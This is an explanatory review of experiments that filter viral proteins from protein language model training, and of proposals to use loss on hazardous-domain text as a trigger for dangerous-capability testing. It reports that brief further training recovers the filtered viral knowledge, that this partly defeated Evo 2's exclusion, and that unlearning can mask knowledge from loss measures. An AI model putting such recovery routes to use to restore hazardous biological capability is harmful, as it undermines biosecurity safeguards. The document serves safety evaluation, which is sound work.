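Virus data is easier to filter from protein datasets than from text, because public databases record which organism each protein came from and a developer can find nearly every viral protein by its label. Filtering text requires a classifier to judge which documents are about virology or medicine, and it makes mistakes. A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 standard kinds, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings, much as a text model learns from sentences. ESM-2, one of the most widely used families, learns by predicting hidden amino acids. Its loss is in nats, as for text, and a model that gave all 20 amino acids equal probability would score ln 20, or 3.00.

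Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions, used these labels in a filtering experiment published in October 2026. They trained ESM-2 models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on about 315 billion tokens each. Some models trained on the full database of 49.5 million sequences and others on versions with some sequences removed. Each filter in the table also removes everything that the filters above it remove:

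| What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of the database |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses, plus similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.8% |

The last filter is included because many viral proteins have close relatives in bacteria, animals or plants. A model could learn about the virus from those relatives even if every protein labeled as viral were removed.

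The team compared the models on three tests:

- **Loss.** The models predicted hidden amino acids in 5,161 held-out viral proteins and 3,000 non-viral ones.
- **Mutation effects.** Laboratories make many variants of a protein and measure how well each one works. The model ranks the same variants by how probable it finds them, and its score is the correlation between the two rankings. The team averaged this over 31 sets of experiments on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins.
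- **Contacts.** Amino acids that are far apart in the chain may touch once the protein folds. The team tested whether a model's internal activity revealed which ones do, using 1,403 viral proteins and as many non-viral ones of similar length.

All three scores are proxies. The researchers could not convert a change in them into a risk of harm, and they know of no benchmark that does so for protein models.

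### Effects on viral and other proteins

On non-viral proteins, filtering changed the loss by no more than 0.008 nats at any size. On viral proteins, the effect grew with the model:

| Model size (weights) | Rise in viral loss, all viruses removed | Change in viral mutation score | Further rise in viral loss when similar proteins are also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | less than 0.001 |
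| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | less than 0.001 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | 0.012 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | 0.036 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | 0.086 |

The changes in mutation score are statistically clear only for the two largest models. Precision in predicting contacts in viral proteins fell by 1.6, 1.7 and 2.8 percentage points in the three largest models, while the two largest got slightly better at predicting contacts in other proteins.

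The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with scale, as it did in the language models. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so some of the difference between neighboring sizes could be chance, but the gap in loss grew at all four steps.

Scaling up improved the filtered models about as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but much less on viral proteins. From 8 million to 3 billion weights, the mutation score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the filtered ones, or 36 percent as much. That percentage is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 13 to 60 percent. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models gained 99 percent as much as the unfiltered ones.

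The last column of the table gives some support to the view that general training can substitute for text from the field. The smallest models learned almost nothing about viruses from similar proteins in other organisms, but the largest learned enough that removing those proteins raised the viral loss by another 0.086 nats. If a filter removes only the labeled sequences, a large model can therefore learn more about viruses from the remaining data than a small one can. Even so, the similar proteins did not come close to replacing the viral proteins.

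How well knowledge carries over also seems to depend on what the model is predicting. Filtering hurt predictions of how well a viral protein functions more than predictions of its stability, meaning whether it stays folded. This makes sense if folding follows much the same rules in every organism while a viral protein's function is specific to the virus. The evidence is thin because only six of the viral experiments measured stability.

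Longer training widened the gap too. For models with 650 million weights, removing all viruses raised the viral loss by 0.038 nats after 25,000 training steps and by 0.107 after 150,000. These figures come from a different sample of proteins than the table's. The original ESM-2 models trained for 500,000 steps, so the team expects full-length training would have produced larger effects.

The average loss barely reflects these changes. Viral proteins made up 3 percent of the sample used for the last comparison, so a rise of 0.107 nats in their loss adds about 0.003 nats to the average. The loss on the other 97 percent fell by 0.001 to 0.003 nats. If viral proteins are about as long as the rest, the average rose by between 0.0003 and 0.0023 nats.

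The original ESM-2 model with 650 million weights has a lower loss on non-viral proteins than the team's unfiltered model (1.932 nats against 1.974), as expected after more than three times as many training steps. But its loss on viral proteins is slightly higher (2.204 against 2.189). The difference may come from how the two teams prepared their data.

### Why one virus family dominates the results

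Most of the rise in viral loss comes from one family, the retroviruses, which includes HIV. In the model with 3 billion weights, retroviruses account for about 77 percent of the total increase among families with at least 20 test proteins.

Retroviruses make up 18 percent of the viral proteins in the test set but only 3 percent of those in the training data. The team drew similar numbers of proteins from several groups of viruses, and retroviruses dominate the group that infects humans but is not on official lists of dangerous pathogens. If each group counted in proportion to its share of the training data, the average gap at 650 million weights would be at most about 0.07 nats instead of 0.125.

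The unfiltered models also predicted retroviral proteins unusually well, so filtering could worsen their predictions more. At 3 billion weights, the unfiltered model's loss on these proteins was 1.05 nats, compared with 1.64 on its next-best family. Filtering generally raised loss more on families that the unfiltered model predicted well, with a correlation of about 0.5. Perhaps the retroviral proteins in the database resemble one another closely, which would give a model many examples of the same patterns.

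Retroviruses also account for just over half of the total drop in mutation scores at 3 billion weights. Their average score fell by 0.342 over six sets of experiments. Without them, the average fall across all viruses would be about 0.07 instead of 0.124. No other family showed a fall that the team could confidently distinguish from chance. The score for the family that includes influenza fell by only 0.018. ESM-2 is weak on viral proteins compared with other protein models, so it may have had little skill there to lose.

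The headline figures therefore describe the average virus poorly, but they do show how specific the missing knowledge is. When the team removed only some virus families from the training data of the 650-million-weight models, the loss rose mainly on those families and changed little on the remaining viruses. The exceptions were mostly families with too few test proteins for a reliable estimate. For these models, training on one virus family does not make up for the absence of another.

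### How little training separates the two kinds of model

The team also measured how much further training on the excluded sequences the filtered models needed to close the gap. The model with 3 billion weights matched its unfiltered counterpart's loss on viral sequences after 14 to 24 exaFLOPs of further training (an exaFLOP is 10^18 operations). The range is wide because the researchers tested that model at only four points.

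The original training run used far more. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token,

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (3.15 × 10^11) ≈ 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 5,700 exaFLOPs

The further training took between 0.2 and 0.4 percent as much compute as the original run. This range, calculated from the paper's figures, is probably too high, because the researchers' method of counting overstates the compute used in the further training.

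A testing schedule that requires a new test whenever training compute grows fourfold would not have triggered one here. Catching up on viruses raised the model's total compute to at most 1.004 times its original value. A fourfold increase would have taken another 17,000 exaFLOPs, 700 to 1,200 times as much as the model needed to catch up.

Effective compute would have been even less informative. In the models with 650 million weights, the loss on non-viral proteins rose slightly while the viral gap closed. The gap of 0.36 to 0.44 nats appears to apply only to the group dominated by retroviruses. The average gap over all the viral test proteins was 0.125 to 0.161 nats. If viral proteins make up 0.88 percent of the average, as in the training data, the aggregate loss would have risen by roughly 0.01 to 0.025 nats.

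The recovery extended beyond the loss to viral mutations, where the retrained model caught up with the unfiltered one at 3 billion weights. When the team then trained both models on the same laboratory measurements, their scores on viral proteins were within 0.001 of each other.

Training on laboratory measurements of only non-viral proteins also closed part of the gap, but most of it remained. On a held-out set of viral experiments, the filtered model scored 0.116 below the unfiltered model before either had trained on any laboratory measurements, and 0.091 below it after both had trained on the non-viral ones.

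Larger models did not need proportionally less training to catch up. On one group of viruses, the compute needed rose from 0.1–0.2 percent of the original compute at 150 million weights to 0.3–0.4 percent at 650 million. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medical text. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models improved faster per step but also had a wider gap to close.

This is close to a worst case for a testing schedule, because all the further training was on the missing field. A developer who changes a general mixture would add other material too, so they would need more compute to produce the same gain. A late training phase devoted to one field would be closer to this case.

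### Evo 2 and ESM3

Maiwald and colleagues tested only one architecture, and they caution that filtering may work less well for models that look up related proteins while making a prediction. Two well-known biological models with other designs had their training data filtered in a similar way before release.

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, is a DNA model with up to 40 billion weights. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report training it on 9.3 trillion tokens from every domain of life. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes but kept those that infect bacteria. The model predicted the excluded genomes poorly. The probabilities it gave to variants of human viral proteins did not correlate with how well those variants worked, although it predicted the effects of mutations in bacterial and human proteins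 well. When the developers tried to generate human viral proteins with it, the results were effectively random.

EvolutionaryScale trained the open version of ESM3, a protein model, without data related to viruses and without some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins, according to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. Maiwald and colleagues report that excluding this data substantially lowered the model's mutation scores on viral proteins but had little effect on those on other proteins.

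The Evo 2 result is harder to interpret because the developers did not train an unfiltered version for comparison. Without one, it is unclear how much the filter contributed to the model's poor scores on human viruses.

Later tests suggest that the exclusion is less complete than the first results implied. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found that further training on excluded material improved Evo 2's predictions for viruses it had not seen. Scale AI and several research partners concluded that some harmful knowledge may remain in the model despite the filtering. Brixi and colleagues had warned that further training might get around the exclusion.

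Evo 2 can also tell viruses apart reasonably well. In *ViroBench*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 66 DNA and RNA models on virus tasks, including assigning viruses from unfamiliar genera to the right taxonomic groups. The largest Evo 2 scored 58 out of 100, compared with 76 for a model trained on a wide range of viruses and 40 for the first Evo, whose training data had the same exclusion. The researchers take this as a sign that scale can make up for missing data.

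That reading gives scale too much credit. Every model in the test received some training on labeled viruses, and a simple network with no pretraining scored 66. A good score is therefore weak evidence of what a model knew before that training, and even weaker evidence that it can predict how a mutation affects a virus, the task Evo 2 failed.

*ViroBench* also includes a model with 7 billion weights that scored 70 despite training on no viral sequences. Ye and colleagues suggest that it learned from fragments of ancient viruses embedded in host genomes. If so, sorting by organism separates out viral data less cleanly for DNA than for proteins, since a genome labeled as an animal's can contain viral material.

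### Controlling access to the data

If a model's ability on a virus depends on data from that virus's own family, a government could limit dangerous models by restricting the data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five levels, based on what a model could learn from each kind of data:

| Level | What a model could learn | Access |
|---|---|---|
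| 0 | Nothing of special concern (the vast majority of biological data) | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with records of use |
| 2 | How animal viruses spread between species or escape detection | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural strains | Screening in advance |

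At the two highest levels, researchers would bring their code to a secure computing environment and take away only checked results. An independent board would set the rules, which would apply to both companies and publicly funded laboratories. Scientists would have guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. Restrictions would lift for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing matters most.

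Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed such a framework. But according to the paper, the researchers endorsed only data controls in general, and the five levels are its authors' suggestion for designing them.

The ESM-2 experiments, which share two authors with the proposal, support its central assumption that a model needs data close to the ability in question. They give less support to its assumption that laboratory measurements of what a virus does matter more than its bare sequence, which led Bloomfield and colleagues to place most sequences at level 1. The unfiltered ESM-2 models trained only on sequences, and at 3 billion weights, including viral sequences was enough to raise their mutation scores on viral proteins by 0.124 over the filtered models. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their levels would need revision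 if models can generalize well enough from sequences.

The proposal also covers only new data. Most of the viral sequences relevant to protein models are already public, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, so the controls would do little to stop someone from training a model like the ones in their study. The controls could matter more for future laboratory measurements, which are expensive to produce and held by few people so far.

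## Loss on domain text as an early warning of dangerous capability

In the protein experiments, the loss on viral proteins changed considerably while the average loss barely changed. A developer of language models could get an early warning from similar changes by keeping a held-out set of text from each hazardous field and measuring the loss on each set throughout training. If the loss on any set fell far enough, the developer would run a new dangerous capability assessment, even if the aggregate loss had not changed. The developer would use the domain loss only to decide when to test, and would still need the assessment to establish what the model can do.

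### Building the measure

The test text has to stay out of the training data, which is difficult because scientific papers also circulate as preprints, quotations and summaries. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian company Yandex, describes a common precaution. The team searched its corpus for runs of words that also appeared in its school and university test questions, and removed the matching text. This kind of search misses paraphrases, so part of the test set should be unpublished text.

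A fall in loss on virology papers may mean only that the model has become better at predicting scientific papers. A control set of general research papers in the same format helps distinguish this from a gain in virology knowledge. Roland and colleagues included general research papers in their main training data and processed them exactly like the specialist ones, so that differences between fields would reflect knowledge rather than formatting. If loss falls by 0.20 nats on virology papers and by 0.15 on the control papers, most of the gain is general. The developer should still use the full 0.20 nats for the trigger, because a general gain also makes a model more useful for virology.

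To compare models with different tokenizers, the developer needs to measure loss in bits per byte and score every model on the same documents. A fixed set becomes less reliable as its contents leak onto the web. When the developer replaces the set, it can also score the last assessed model on the new one, so that it doesn't mistake a change in the text for a change in the model.

The kind of text also matters. Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SuperValid*, built test sets for six broad domains, including general knowledge, mathematics and programming. A language model extracted the main concepts from benchmark questions, a search tool found related web pages, a second model discarded the irrelevant ones, and the first model rewrote the rest as varied questions, analyses and solutions. The researchers then checked how well the loss on different kinds of text predicted open models' scores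 on knowledge exams:

| Text used to measure the loss | Typical error in the predicted score |
|---|---|
| Benchmark questions with the answers filled in | 8.5 points |
| Related web pages, unedited | 4.8 points |
| Web pages rewritten around the concepts | 2.6 points |

A developer that only sets aside virology papers would be using a measure like the one in the middle row. Rewriting the papers should give a better measure, but in a hazardous field this requires asking a model to write hazardous text.

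Since most words in a paper say little about its subject, the developer can also give more weight to the tokens that carry facts:

weighted loss = Σ(wₜ·ℓₜ) ÷ Σwₜ

Here ℓₜ is the loss on token t and wₜ is its weight. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tests 80 measures of this form on worked solutions to hard problems, combining ten statistics with eight weightings. When only one measure was allowed, the one selected most often was the share of tokens on which the model's top prediction matched the solution, weighted toward rare tokens. Some of the other weightings depend on the model's uncertainty and would be unsuitable for a trigger, because the weights would change from one model to the next. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) avoids choosing weights by hand by training a second network to predict test scores from the losses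 on individual tokens.

For the most sensitive material, the test set is itself a hazard. Measuring loss requires only running the model over the text, so the text can stay on a secure server like those Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data. Only the average losses need to leave the server. But the developer would have to put its model there, which creates another security problem. Published papers on neighboring subjects are easier to handle but test hazardous knowledge less directly.

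### A trigger rule with numbers

Anthropic's old rule called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute. The equivalent for a single field is to reassess when a new model's domain loss reaches the level that the last assessed model's recipe would have needed four times the compute to reach:

L* = E + (L₀ − E)·4^(−α)

where:

- L* is the domain loss that triggers an assessment.
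- L₀ is the last assessed model's loss on the same text.
- E and α are the floor and exponent of that recipe's scaling curve in the field.

Suppose the last assessed model has a virology loss of 2.58 nats, with a floor of 1.58 and an exponent of 0.15. The trigger is 1.58 + 1.0 × 0.812, or 2.39 nats. The model's aggregate loss is 2.70 nats, with a floor of 1.70 and the same exponent. Model A repeats that model's training recipe but ends with a phase rich in virology papers. Model B uses over four times the compute, on data with most of the virology text removed.

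| | Last assessed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate loss | 2.70 | 2.69 | 2.50 |
| Compute multiple from aggregate loss | 1 | 1.07 | 4.4 |
| Virology loss | 2.58 | 2.35 | 2.50 |
| Compute multiple from virology loss | 1 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| Aggregate rule | – | No test | Test |
| Domain rule | – | Test | No test |

The aggregate rule alone would not trigger testing of Model A, even though the model had used up nearly all of a sixfold safety margin in virology. Shilov and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia with and without biology articles, and their results show that aggregate loss and domain loss can diverge this way in practice.

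Model B is the reverse case, but it should still be assessed because it reasons better than its predecessor and could make better use of a virology paper that someone gave it. It is therefore safest to add the domain rule to the aggregate rule and require a test when either one is met.

Under the aggregate rule, a new data mixture can use up the safety margin by improving the model in a hazardous field beyond its general improvement, because the rule does not measure that extra gain. The domain rule also addresses this problem, since loss on text from the field reflects both kinds of improvement. If the developer measures it often enough and it tracks the capability, a new mixture cannot use up the margin unnoticed.

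Each field needs its own curve, because a single required drop in loss would be too strict for some fields and too lax for others. Extending the trends in Held and colleagues' models trained on Nemotron-CC to four times the largest budget gives triggers of 1.36 bits per byte for science and engineering questions and 1.31 for humanities questions. To reach these triggers, the loss would have to fall by 0.20 on the science and engineering questions and by 0.30 on the humanities questions.

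The floor is hard to estimate for a small field, but it matters little over such a short distance. A curve with no floor but the same slope at the last assessed model puts the virology trigger at 2.38 instead of 2.39. The slope matters more, and a developer has to estimate it from smaller models trained with the old recipe. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Small-Scale Experiments* how easily this estimate can go wrong. With 4 combinations of training settings at each model size, they could see no scaling law, while 64 gave a rough one and 256 an accurate one. Their models had only 4 to 34 million weights, and they found that larger models are less sensitive to their settings. If the smallest models in a series are badly tuned, their losses are too high, which makes the curve look too steep and the trigger come too late.

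Near the trigger, an error of 0.01 nats in the loss changes the compute multiple by about 9 percent, and an error of 0.1 nats changes it by a factor of about 2.4. Sampling error need not be a problem. If per-token losses have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average over a million independent tokens has a standard error of 0.003 nats. Tokens in the same document are not independent, so the true error is larger, but comparing two models on the same text removes much of that error.

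The late cut in the learning rate could also carry a model past the trigger in its last few days of training. To check for this in advance, the developer can copy a checkpoint, train the copy briefly at a lower learning rate, and measure its loss.

### From loss to test scores

The best argument for using loss is that it shows progress before exams do. Rathi and Radford tested their smaller models on medical exams, but even the unfiltered models were too weak for the results to be meaningful. Loss on medical articles still separated filtered from unfiltered models at every size. Shilov and colleagues relied on loss for the same reason. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found benchmark scores too noisy to rank training methods in models with 150 million weights. In those models, a difference of 0.05 nats in loss corresponded to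 only one or two points of average accuracy.

The link that Held and colleagues found between loss on exam answers and accuracy follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Sun and colleagues use the same kind of curve:

accuracy = g + (1 − g) ÷ (1 + exp(k·(L − m)))

where g is the score from guessing, k sets how steep the curve is, and m is the loss at its midpoint. With illustrative values of g = 0.25, k = 5 and m = 1.8:

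| Domain loss (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2.6 | 26.3% |
| 2.4 | 28.6% |
| 2.2 | 33.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.2% |
| 1.8 | 62.5% |

The first fall of 0.2 nats, slightly more than the trigger requires, raises accuracy by only 2.3 points. A developer could easily miss that gain on a test of 868 questions like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, because each score has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. The third fall of the same size raises accuracy by 11 points, but a developer watching the loss would already have had two warnings by then.

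The curve flattens again near the top, so loss can also show progress once a model answers most questions correctly. This end of the curve may be more useful to frontier developers, because even Llama 3.1 8B scores far above chance on the full WMDP-Bio. For large models, early warning near chance matters mainly on harder tasks, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed.

For such tasks, a developer can measure the loss on a correct written answer instead of waiting for the model to produce one. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) did this for mathematics, trivia and programming tests on which small models score close to zero. Loss on the correct answers, measured in bits per byte, followed a single curve when plotted against general validation loss, across model sizes and several ways of stretching limited data. This result also supports the other side of the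 dispute, because general loss predicted the loss on the answers.

Yandex's results suggest the opposite. The team trained models with about 5 and 10 billion weights under different settings and compared their ranking by loss with their ranking by average benchmark score. Agreement was 42 percent when the team measured loss on held-out training documents. It rose to 87 percent on selected web pages, 93 percent on benchmark text and 94 percent on selected code. These higher figures are somewhat inflated, since the team had picked the code sets for their agreement with programming benchmarks. Even so, among models trained by one team, the choice of test text greatly affected how well the two rankings agreed.

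Held and colleagues' curve starts from the loss on exam answers, whereas the proposed trigger would use the loss on text from the field, such as papers. Linking the two is an extra step. Sun and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for that link, but their six domains did not include security or any hazardous science.

### Where the link breaks

Lourie and colleagues build their method on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. The finding does not cover changes in the data mixture, which is a reason to distrust aggregate loss after such a change. A developer also cannot assume that an old curve relating domain loss to test scores will still hold. Lourie and colleagues also cite a study in which as few as 39 percent of tasks scaled reliably.

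A change of architecture can also change how loss relates to capability. *SMELT* (2026) tests a design that passes text through some of the same layers more than once. Curves relating validation loss to benchmark scores were fitted on 96 runs of an ordinary design. The new models scored higher on MMLU than these curves predicted from their loss, and the excess grew with scale. A trigger based on loss would have come too late for such a model, so a major change of architecture is itself a reason to test. Training settings can matter too. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which models with identical loss differed in accuracy, apparently because training had led some to solutions that small changes to the weights would barely affect.

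Loss is least accurate at ranking reasoning models. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 of them, from six families and with 0.6 to 70 billion weights, on competition mathematics, graduate science and other hard tests. The rank correlation between these results and loss on general web text was 0.36. Using more relevant text did not help by itself, since a measure based on loss on expert solutions reached only 0.33. A combination of all 80 statistics reached 0.81 on tests that the researchers had not used to choose it.

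This result matters for the proposal because planning and troubleshooting are more like those tests than like recall. But comparing models from different companies, with different post-training, is harder than comparing successive models from one developer. The better measure also had to be trained on other models' scores on similar tests, so a safety team would need models with known results in the hazardous field or one close to it.

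A model can also lose one skill within a field while keeping another. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compressed language models and tested them on financial tasks. Loss on Wikipedia text ranked the compression methods correctly for classifying financial text, but not for answering numerical questions. One compressed model kept much of its skill at classification but lost most of its numerical ability. The study did not measure loss on financial text, which might have been a better predictor, but an average over a whole field could still hide such a difference between skills. Measuring loss on separate sets of text for, say, pathogen biology and laboratory methods would reduce that risk.

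### Style, confidence and knowledge

A model can lower its loss on virology papers by learning their vocabulary and phrasing without learning many facts. Two published analyses of individual tokens are relevant here, and they seem at first to disagree. In Roland and colleagues' sample sentences, the extra loss fell mainly on specialist terms. Shilov and colleagues plotted token losses throughout their biology test set and found that removing biology moderately raised the loss across a broad range of tokens.

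The two results are compatible. Shilov and colleagues wanted to rule out that a few very bad predictions had inflated the average, and by that standard a moderate rise in loss on a fifth of the tokens would count as broad. Roland and colleagues shaded each word by its increase in loss, with the darkest color starting at about the 90th percentile of increases, so small increases would hardly show. They also chose the sentences to illustrate the effect. Shilov and colleagues' analysis is better evidence because it covers a whole test set and first corrects for words that were rare in the model's training data.

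Neither analysis separates knowledge of facts from familiarity with vocabulary. A model may fail to predict "scission", a term from nuclear physics, because it has not learned the physics or because the word was rare in its training data. One way to distinguish the two is to change one fact in a true sentence and measure how much more probability the model assigns to the true version than to the false one. Both versions have the same style and nearly the same words, so a growing gap between them is good evidence of knowledge.

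Loss also depends on how confident a model is in its predictions. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that perplexity, and therefore loss, does not always favor the more accurate model. For example, a model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 in 60 cases out of 100 and 0.2 in the other 40 has an average loss of 0.95 nats. A model that gives the correct token 0.9 in 70 cases and 0.01 in the other 30 is right more often, but its average loss is 1.46 nats. The developer can detect such a gain in accuracy by recording how often the correct token is the model's first choice, which takes no extra computation.

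Loss is also a poor way to evaluate methods that act on it directly. Rathi and Radford point out that their loss-masking filter stops the model from learning to predict medical tokens, which gives the filter an advantage on any test that measures loss on medical text. They therefore also tested their largest models on exams and open-ended questions. Similarly, a developer that selects filters by the domain loss they produce can no longer use that loss as an independent check.

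### Synthetic training text

The experiments with biographies and rephrased documents showed that synthetic data can teach facts without much effect on loss measured on natural text. Sun and colleagues tested whether a better test set solves this. They trained a model on 2 trillion tokens, raised the share of synthetic text halfway through, and measured the loss every 25 billion tokens. The relationship between loss and test scores changed abruptly at the halfway point when they measured loss on ordinary held-out data, but stayed nearly the same when they measured it on their rewritten domain text.

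That is encouraging, but a language model wrote the test text, so a model trained on similar prose might predict it better because of its style. Testing on both natural and rewritten text gives some protection, since a gain that appears only on the rewritten text would need further investigation before the developer attributes it to knowledge.

### Documents, post-training and tools

Domain loss measures the knowledge in a model's weights, but a user can supply knowledge the weights lack by giving the model a document, as the tests with biology abstracts in *Deep Ignorance* showed. In a comparison by Yandex, a smaller model with web search did much better on short factual questions than a larger model without it.

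The Yandex team notes that stored knowledge still helps a model write good search queries and combine facts from several sources. The team also found that adding irrelevant documents to the prompt lowered scores on factual questions by 30 to 40 percent. Training the model on examples with such distractions cut the drop to 10 percent. That training made the model better at using a search tool, but detecting the improvement requires a test that gives the model documents or a search tool, because loss on virology papers would not have revealed it.

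Post-training further weakens the link between domain loss and capability. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) compared models after different kinds of post-training and found a correlation of 0.38 between improvements in perplexity and accuracy. With another kind of added material, the correlation was 0.30 and not statistically significant. Developers should therefore measure domain loss before post-training and use other evidence afterward.

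Post-training can also hide knowledge from a loss measurement. Shilov and colleagues tried a technique that disrupts what a trained model has learned about a field. The model then had a high loss on biology, but further training on 13 million tokens of biology text returned it to the level of a model trained on unfiltered data. Models that had never trained on the biology articles needed 85 to 92 million tokens to reach that level. High loss after such a treatment is therefore weak evidence of how much knowledge remains easy to recover.

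There is a partial reply for agent skills. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) predicted GPT-4's scores as an agent from simple benchmarks, using a curve fitted only to weaker models. Programming ability contributed most. They also predicted the gains that larger models would get from reasoning step by step. If skills are that closely connected, loss on code and reasoning text could give some warning of better agents. But Ruan and colleagues started from benchmark scores, not loss, and the agents of 2024 did far shorter tasks than current ones. Their results also favor general scale as a guide, since a single factor explained nearly 80 percent of the variation among 77 models.

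### The missing scale from loss to harm

Nobody has shown how many nats of virology loss correspond to a given increase in the risk of an attack. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, helps explain why. It divides the route from model access to harm into stages: obtaining hazardous knowledge, getting past the model's safeguards, and turning its answers into something a person can act on. Domain loss concerns the knowledge stage. The framework does not cover long tasks by autonomous agents or physical laboratory work.

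A trigger does not need such a scale because it compares a new model with one the developer has already assessed. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary round of tests. A missed warning is worse, and the factor of four cannot rule one out because it comes from a policy about effective compute, not from a measurement of risk.

Developers could test the rule on a series of models they have already assessed. They could measure each model's loss on domain text and check whether large gains in assessed hazardous ability followed large falls in loss. If ability rose on several occasions without a matching fall, the rule would be of little use. This check would be far more informative than further experiments on school subjects.

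### The case for testing directly

All these gaps support the simpler view that only direct tests of dangerous capabilities should set the schedule, and that developers should run them often. Direct tests can use the finished model and give it documents and search tools. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), for example, tested a range of models on three sets of questions about hazardous biology, including WMDP-Bio, and compared the results with the models' overall ability, without needing a curve to predict skill from loss.

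Short tests take little compute compared with training, so the usual objection that testing takes too much compute is weak for them. Running a model over a text takes about two operations per weight per token, so scoring a million tokens with a model of 100 billion weights takes 2 × 10^17 FLOP. A training run of 10^25 FLOP uses 50 million times as much. A few hundred multiple-choice questions contain fewer than a million tokens and take even less compute.

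Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, reduce the number of questions further with a method from human exams. They first estimate each question's difficulty from existing models' results. The method then gives a new model questions suited to its estimated ability and updates that estimate after each answer. It also uses the probability that the model gives to the correct option, which carries more information than a right or wrong mark. With 50 questions per benchmark, the method matched or beat the usual approach. It also avoids converting loss to a score, a step that Truong and colleagues describe as sensitive to how the curve is fitted. A developer could run such a test at every checkpoint.

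Tests of practical help measure the danger most directly, but they are much more expensive. They may need experts to grade the answers, software environments for the model to work in, and people to search for better prompts. Anthropic's experience with its three-month interval suggests that there is a limit to how often developers can run them.

| | Domain loss | Short question sets | Full assessment |
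|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Very low once the text and curves exist | Very low once the questions are calibrated | Weeks of expert work |
| Delay | Almost none, at any checkpoint | Almost none, but small gains near chance are hard to detect | About a month, and longer if the next round is not yet due |
| Main blind spots | Supplied documents, post-training, tools, agent skills | Practical skill, shortcuts in the questions, refusals | Changes between rounds, abilities that testers fail to draw out |

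The measures in the first two columns each make up for a weakness in the other. A refusal lowers a model's score on questions but doesn't affect a base model's loss on a paper. Question scores are less sensitive to writing style and can show whether a fall in loss reflects factual knowledge. Neither measures practical skill, so neither is a safe basis for postponing a full assessment beyond a fixed date. They can justify bringing one forward, for example when a late training phase rich in virology papers finishes two months before the next assessment is due.
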